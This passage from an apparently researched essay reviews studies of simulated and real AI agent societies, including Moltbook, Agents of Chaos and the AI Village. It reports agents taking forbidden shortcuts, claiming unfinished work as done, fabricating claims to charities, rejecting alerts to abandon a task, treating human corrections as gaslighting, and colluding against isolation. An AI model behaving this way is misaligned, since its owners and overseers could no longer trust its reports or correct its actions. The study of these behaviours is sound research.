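The available actions also matter. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues blocked the official way to complete each of their office tasks, leaving a forbidden shortcut as the only way to succeed. Models took the shortcut in 37 of 210 runs, compared with 4 of 210 when the official route was open. Describing the task as critical made no difference. In a follow-up, two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs, but in only 4 when they had an approved way to report that they were stuck. A simulated town where hungry residents can steal but can't find work or ask for help might have more theft for the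 same reason.

Small choices in the harness can make a model look as if it is resisting human control. In SysAdmin, a security alert sometimes told the model to abandon its task. Azarm and colleagues had no way to send Claude a system message in the middle of a conversation, so the alerts arrived as ordinary user messages. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 percent of them and argued that a genuine alert would have come from the system.

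The researchers also put the names of all upcoming tasks in the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes finished one task and started the next without waiting for instructions, and the judge flagged this as power seeking. The researchers thought some of these cases were closer to confusion. They could have checked this easily by hiding each task's name until that task began.

### A paragraph becomes a bullet list

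In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (May 2026), Ye, Cao and colleagues found that small changes in how a prompt was presented could move cooperation by up to 76 percentage points. Their later paper, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), repeats the test and gives the full procedure.

Two copies of GPT-5.2 play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

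Both agents receive the same description of their character, a strategic player who wants to maximise its long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit in its opponent's behaviour. The description is a short paragraph in one version and a bullet list in the other. The payoffs, the rules and the model stay the same.

In each round, the software shows both agents the history of the game and prompts them to choose a move. If it can't read an answer after a second try, it counts the move as a defection, so a model that answers in an unexpected format will look uncooperative. The researchers ran each version 30 times, calculated the share of cooperative moves in each run, and compared the averages.

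The agents cooperated 98.2 percent of the time with the paragraph and 23.0 percent of the time with the bullet list. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is 62 to 88 points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The two descriptions differ slightly, although Ye and colleagues treat them as equivalent. The paragraph ends with "while staying competitive", whereas the list has a separate line, "Stay strategic and competitive". The extra emphasis may have made defection seem more appropriate, but few researchers would expect such a small difference to matter this much.

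They also changed the description of the game and the layout of the agents' memories. The table shows the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Format of the character description | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Wording of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
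| Layout of the memory | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

Changing the memory layout made a statistically significant difference only for GPT-5.2. A researcher who tested only DeepSeek, or only the memory layout, could easily have concluded that presentation hardly matters.

Using identical copies of a model can amplify the effect of prompt wording. Switching the description from the paragraph to the list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points when it played against simple programs with fixed strategies, compared with 75 when it played against itself. Two copies that read the same description are likely to shift in the same direction, and each then reacts to the other's defections. Claude and Gemini also showed a larger effect when playing against themselves, but DeepSeek showed a smaller one. In a town run by one model, every resident is exposed to the same quirks in the shared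 prompt.

Both papers include a simulated social network run with GPT-5.2. The May paper found that showing agents more posts significantly strengthened echo chambers, while changing how often agents were active had no significant effect. The later paper found the reverse. The papers may have used different settings, but the disagreement suggests that one audit isn't enough to establish which choices matter.

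Some group behaviour is less sensitive to how the prompt is worded. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) tested how agents follow a majority, using five versions of the prompt and three models. The basic pattern appeared with every version, but its strength varied, so for some topics a group could remain stuck on either of two opinions with one prompt but not with another.

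### Claims about people and claims about AI

Much of the PIMMUR criticism applies only to studies that make claims about human society. The auditors explicitly exempt research on how a group of machines behaves. If we want to know whether AI agents form cartels, it doesn't matter whether human shopkeepers would do the same. Identical copies may be what the researcher wants to study, since a company can run many copies of one model.

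If the prompt tells agents to seek influence, their success shows that they can follow the instruction, but not that they would seek influence without it. Agents that recognise a textbook problem may also behave differently in an unfamiliar situation with the same incentives.

Sensitivity to wording isn't a reason to dismiss a result, because the change in behaviour is still real and the sensitivity may itself be a risk. If changing a paragraph into a list can end cooperation, someone could end it by accident while tidying up a prompt. Similarly, a harmless-looking sentence about profit led Fish and colleagues' pricing agents to raise their prices.

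Because of this sensitivity, results from one prompt cannot show how a model usually behaves. Neither 98 percent nor 23 percent is GPT-5.2's usual cooperation rate. A single run can show that a behaviour is possible, but showing how common it is, or why it happens, takes much more evidence. Ye and colleagues likewise recommend stricter checks for explanations than for exploratory work, and the strictest for policy advice.

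### An experiment to separate the four sources

A single experiment could distinguish between four possible reasons the villager stores bread while its neighbours go hungry: reward, a request, imitation, and the bread's usefulness for another goal.

In a simulated village of ten, one resident has a project that needs approval, such as a bridge, festival, school or well. The prompt describes the project and the rules, but it gives no points for bread and doesn't mention influence or saving. If the resident still hoards bread, the reason can't be a reward for bread or a direct request to hoard it.

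The researchers then vary two things, which produces four worlds. In half of the runs, the villagers vote on the project and may accept bread in exchange for their votes. In the other half, an outside engineer judges only the written plan, so spare bread can't help win approval. In half of the runs in each group, the researchers also replace the village with numbered accounts and tokens but keep the rules the same.

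A smaller set of runs adds rewards and instructions, two possible sources of power seeking that the neutral prompt leaves out. Some agents earn a point for every loaf, and others are asked directly to build up influence. These runs also test whether the measurement works. If it can't detect hoarding when agents have been asked or rewarded to hoard, finding none in the other runs is very little evidence that those agents didn't hoard.

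| Source of hoarding | Expected result |
|---|---|
| A reward for bread | Hoarding rises when each loaf earns a point |
| A request in the prompt | Hoarding rises when the prompt asks for influence |
| Imitation of stories | Hoarding falls when accounts and tokens replace the village |
| Usefulness for another goal | Hoarding falls when bread cannot buy votes |

More than one of these may be true. The timing of the hoarding also helps explain it, because an agent that keeps storing bread after the villagers have approved the bridge must have a reason other than getting it approved.

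The agents may also hoard because they are confused. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that a model may delete important material because of conflicting instructions or a misunderstanding. The researchers should therefore ask separate copies of the model whether spare bread would help the project and what they think the experiment is testing. The second question matters because the version with numbered accounts may look more like a textbook game than the village version does. If so, agents might hoard less in that version because they recognise the game, rather than because the story has been removed.

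Each prompt needs several neutral wordings, including a paragraph and a list. With four worlds, four projects, five wordings and two runs of each combination, the main experiment takes 160 runs. Suppose the resident hoards in 40 percent of runs when bread can buy votes and in 20 percent when it can't. With 80 runs in each condition, the experiment would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The same 160 runs can also be used to compare the village with the accounts. Emergence World's published figures cover only one run per town.

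If the instrumental convergence thesis is right, hoarding should increase with usefulness for every project, not just the bridge, so testing the thesis would take more runs. The main experiment has only 20 runs on each side per project. Getting 80 on each side for all four projects would take 640 runs.

The researchers should define hoarding before they start. For example, they could count a run as hoarding if the resident ever holds at least ten more loaves than it can eat before the run ends while a neighbour has none. Ye and colleagues have designed an audit card on which researchers state their claim, list the changes they will test and decide in advance what results would show that the claim holds up under those changes. Here, they might require hoarding to be more common in at least four of the five wordings when bread can buy votes. If that happens with only one wording, the result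 applies to that prompt and not to the model in general.

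## What simulated societies tell us about deployed agents

Unlike the simulated villager who stores bread, most deployed agents (AI agents that do real work or act on real systems) have a human principal, a person or company on whose behalf they act. The table lists this and other differences that could affect power seeking. The last column is a judgement based on how each feature works, not a measurement.

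| Feature | Simulated worlds | Typical real use | Power seeking in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | Often broad, such as to thrive; set by researchers | Usually a specific task; set by a user | Likelier |
| Human principals | Usually none | An owner who can object or correct the agent | Likelier |
| Stakes | No real person gains or loses | Money, private data, reputations | Unclear |
| Permitted actions | Theft, violence, voting | Files, email, code, payments | Likelier for open aggression, less likely for gaining access |
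| Death or shutdown | Agents die without food or energy | The task ends or the owner stops the agent | Likelier |
| Identity | A name, a character, often rivals | Often an assistant with no personal history | Likelier |
| Memory | Often the whole run | Often one task, sometimes months | Likelier, compared with short tasks |
| Monitoring | Full logs, but few interventions | Patchy logs, but people can step in | Unclear |
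| Chance to start again | The world resets and winnings disappear | Gains and damage last | Less likely |

An agent told to thrive never has enough resources, while an agent filing an expense report needs only enough to finish it. Saving up also does less to protect a deployed agent from being shut down. A resident of Emergence World can buy more life with credits, but a deployed agent can rarely get more time from its owner this way.

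Having a principal doesn't always discourage power seeking, because the principal may want power too. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* describes a real gathering where people's agents could negotiate for them. If such an agent drives a hard bargain, its owner benefits. A company that tells its agents to maximise profit is in much the same position as the designers of the vending-machine contests.

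Real stakes could make agents behave better or worse than they do in simulations. Claude Fable 5 skipped a payment partly because its customers were simulated, and real customers might have restrained it. But real money can buy computing power, which a simulated town's credits can't. The effect of monitoring is also unclear, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, or worse because it thinks nothing is real.

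An agent's behavior depends heavily on its tools. Akkil and colleagues gave their residents tools for punching and intimidating. An office agent has neither, but it may be able to edit its own instructions or obtain new passwords, which few simulated towns allow. A peaceful town is therefore weak evidence that the same model would be safe with administrator access to a computer.

### Moltbook: attention without much influence

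Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Its agents post, comment and vote in topic-based communities. Most run on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to a user's computer and accounts. OpenClaw prompts the model at regular intervals to work through a checklist. Moltbook is closer to real use than a simulated town, because its agents have human owners and nobody can rerun it with one thing changed.

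Attention on Moltbook, measured by upvotes, was extremely concentrated. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) studied 15,083 active accounts over the platform's first twelve days and found a Gini coefficient of 0.992 for upvotes, compared with 0.601 for the number of posts. Upvotes would be that unequal if fewer than 1 percent of accounts shared them all equally and the rest got none. Accounts that joined early had far more upvotes, but the paper did not correct for the extra time those accounts had to collect them. Incoming interactions were less concentrated. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) reports that the top 10 percent of agents received nearly half of them.

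The agents at the top of this apparent hierarchy kept changing. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) ranked agents each day by how much attention they received, giving more weight to attention from popular agents.

The same researchers tested whether agents influenced one another. They compared each agent's next ten posts with its best- and worst-rated posts from the previous ten. Agents' posts moved no closer to their popular ones than they did when the researchers randomly shuffled the ratings. Commenting on a post didn't make an agent's later posts more like that post either.

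Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion in *MoltNet*. They report that agents posted more after their most popular post, and that conflict early in a thread made later conflict more likely. When a flood of automated token-trading messages hit the site, 305 of the 886 posts discussing it in other communities were complaints. The complaints are good evidence that agents react to each other. The posting result is weaker because it is based on the share of an agent's posts that came after its most popular one. If the second of ten posts was the most popular, that share is 80 percent even if the agent never changed its pace.

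Agents also seem to have done little to win an audience. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) found in *Form Without Function* that 91.4 percent of agents that started threads on Moltbook never returned to them. For most of the period studied, though, the platform's checklist didn't tell agents to look for replies. Other instructions had large effects. When Moltbook limited what newcomers could do on their first day, their activity fell by 88 percent. After the checklist was rewritten to discourage posting just because time had passed, daily posts fell by 48 percent.

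Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that agents follow the checklist and ignore general advice. This is mostly convincing, but the new checklist also made answering replies the top priority, yet agents did not take part in more of their own threads than before over the next four days.

A longer study, *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026), followed the site for nearly five months. It found that each agent's writing became less varied and that agents became slightly more alike. The exceptions tended to have owners who supplied unusual material and stepped in when their agents became repetitive. These are correlations, based partly on interviews with 11 owners and a survey of 53.

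#### How much of it was human

Moltbook became famous for agents that founded a religion, wrote manifestos against humanity and discussed their own consciousness. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate agents acting on their own from those prompted by people, using the regularity of their posts:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

An agent that posts on a timer should have similar gaps between posts, and so a low coefficient of variation. Li classified accounts with values below 0.5 as autonomous and those with values above 1 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 percent fell into the autonomous group and 54.8 percent the human-influenced group.

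These shares are less certain than they appear because an agent can post irregularly without human influence. A security breach took the site offline for 44 hours during the two weeks Li studied. If the calculation counts that gap, an agent that posted exactly every four hours except during the shutdown would have a CoV of about 1.02 and be classified as human-influenced. An agent that wakes on a timer but posts only when it finds something interesting would also look irregular.

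Li found that no clearly autonomous agent had started any of six viral themes, but could classify only four of the originators by timing. With 15.3 percent of accounts counted as autonomous, four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous accounts about half the time.

Other evidence for human involvement is stronger. Li recounts that the security company Wiz traced a claimed 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 human accounts, and that journalists found people could post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several famous screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist. Even a post that an agent wrote unaided may reflect its owner's wishes. *When Agents Talk* (2026) notes that owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs and personality, and compares the result to a programmable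 persona. People were clearly behind much of the most striking behaviour, but nobody can say exactly how much.

### Agents of Chaos: obedience to the wrong people

Moltbook's agents mostly talked, but *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) gave six agents email accounts, persistent memory, files and control of their own virtual computers. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, but other people could also talk to it. For two weeks in February, twenty researchers made ordinary requests of the agents or tried to make them fail.

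The agents often obeyed people who had no authority over them. Some revealed private information, damaged systems, wasted computing resources or passed unsafe practices to other agents. Several reported that they had finished a job when they hadn't. In other cases, they resisted the researchers' attempts to make them misbehave.

Few of these failures look like power seeking. One agent disabled its own email program while trying to protect a stranger's secret, which left it less able to act. The agents could schedule work for themselves, but they rarely did and usually asked their owners for instructions, even when told to act independently. Such an agent might be useful to a person who wants power, because it could give them access to the owner's files.

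Shapira and colleagues set out to find weaknesses, not to measure how often they occur. They also gave the agents more access than OpenClaw's security advice recommends, so we can't infer from the study how an ordinary, better-protected agent would behave.

### The AI Village: months of assigned work

The research group AI Digest has run the AI Village, a project in which language-model agents work as a team, since April 2025. Each agent has a computer, internet access and a memory, and all share a group chat. The organisers usually choose the goals, such as raising money for charity or running a shop. Kozobarich writes in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that the team has grown from four agents to 27 and now works eight hours a day.

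The agents have had unusually direct chances to seek influence. One week, the organisers asked them to elect a leader who would choose the next goal. AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week’s goal!*, a summary written by a language model, describes a three-way tie and a runoff that DeepSeek-V3.2 won. The team then spent three days fixing a text game.

In July 2026, AI Village's organisers invited its agents to train a leader for themselves. Their post *AIs finetune their own leader* reports that the agents tried to use a model too small to navigate the Village, until the humans suggested a more capable one. The post calls this a "complete lack of ambition". Poor planning is the simpler explanation, though agents that want to be left alone might also choose a weak leader.

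One agent did gain a lot of influence by accident. While planning an event in 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. The other agents came to believe the list was real, and the team lost more than eight hours. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the agents came from several companies, so mixing models didn't stop the false belief from spreading. The organisers removed o3 after months of similar trouble. Like Ada's settlement plan, the list mattered because others built their work around it, but o3 gained nothing obvious from it.

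The AI Village team also looked for deliberate dishonesty. In 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning, they found 64 cases, about one per 1,700 summaries, in which an agent expressed an intention to make something up and then did so. The count excludes the many falsehoods that agents didn't plan in writing. For instance, Claude agents wrote to charities and others with invented claims about partnerships. These lies served the assigned goal, whereas the false pleas for credits in Emergence World served the agent itself.

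Kozobarich describes a more worrying habit of agents trusting their shared records over human corrections. They once voted out a colleague after a technical failure, then let the vote stand even after an administrator explained what had happened. Another time, they spent a day looking for a document that had never existed and treated the humans' correction as gaslighting. People would find it harder to correct a team that behaves this way, even though these agents weren't trying to take control.

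### Groups of agents in the 2026 news

TECH+'s *約1,200のAIエージェントはなぜ「集団暴走」したのか OpenAIの事故で何が起きた？* (2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from each other shared information and divided up work during an internal exercise. According to collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used a public website to share answers to their assigned tasks.

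Neither case was an ordinary commercial deployment, but in both, agents with assigned work found ways to cooperate that their developers hadn't intended. This weakens the idea that such agents will simply work separately. Useful contacts and information can be a form of power, and these agents seem to have sought them to finish their tasks, even though they had no town, personality or goal to thrive.

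### Which findings carry over

Simulations match real use most closely in bargaining. Stronger models got better terms than weaker ones from the same family, both in a simulated supply chain and when Anthropic's agents traded employees' real belongings. Early agents also had an advantage in both simulation and real use. The first agents to choose songs in a simulation shaped which songs later became popular, and Moltbook's early accounts collected the most upvotes. However, early arrivals also do better on human social networks, so researchers could have predicted this without a simulation.

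In Agents of Chaos, unsafe practices spread between agents. This resembles normative drift, although people in that study were deliberately causing trouble. Hoarding and lasting domination have no clear counterpart on Moltbook, in Agents of Chaos or in the AI Village. Agents wasted computing resources, but that is different from hoarding them. The killings in Sugarscape and the arson in Emergence World have no direct equivalent for agents that work through email accounts and files.

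No researchers seem to have published a forecast from a simulated society and later checked it against deployed agents. Project Sid had a spreading religion more than a year before Moltbook did, but this doesn't count as a successful forecast, because Project Sid's designers had planted the priests and a person probably helped start Moltbook's religion. Smallville's residents kept up relationships and planned a party, which might have led someone to expect lively conversation on Moltbook, but most of those who posted there never went back to read the replies.

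People outside the system can also make a reasonable forecast wrong. The AI Village raised about $2,000 for charity in 2025. A year later, much more capable agents raised $510. In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky attributes the drop mainly to fewer people following the project. A simulation without a human audience would probably have predicted an increase.

### Testing the town or testing the team

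Emergence argues for long tests of whole populations by comparing ordinary agent tests to exams rather than observations of the real world, Live Science reports. In *Import AI 447*, Clark draws a similar lesson from Agents of Chaos, writing that evaluation will have to study how agents interact with each other and their surroundings. The AI Village supports this, because testing any agent other than o3 alone would not have revealed that it would work for a day on o3's imaginary contacts.

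The opposing view is that artificial towns are weak evidence of how agents behave when doing assigned work. Designers give the residents their characters, needs and enemies, and the PIMMUR audit found that prompts often steer agents towards the expected result. Lee and colleagues, who want a science of agent societies, say that a planner, a programmer and a reviewer working on the same software are not a society, because none of them has a goal of its own. If so, findings about feuds and elections may not apply to the teams that companies are most likely to deploy.

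That is a good argument against relying on simulated towns, but not against testing agents in groups. Import AI (2026) describes a test much closer to real work. Google DeepMind gave 100 agents 71 maths problems, a message board and a shared library, and told them not to cheat. The newsletter's headline calls them "cheating math agents". A company could test its own teams of agents this way, with the models, tools and permissions it plans to release.

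Simulated towns could still be useful in safety testing if their predictions are correct. Before deploying five different teams of agents, for example, a company could use simulations to forecast which of two models will exceed its permissions more often in each team. Random guessing would get all five right only about 3 percent of the time, if the cases are independent. The company should also make the same forecasts from cheaper tests of single agents, because it doesn't need the simulations if those tests are just as accurate.
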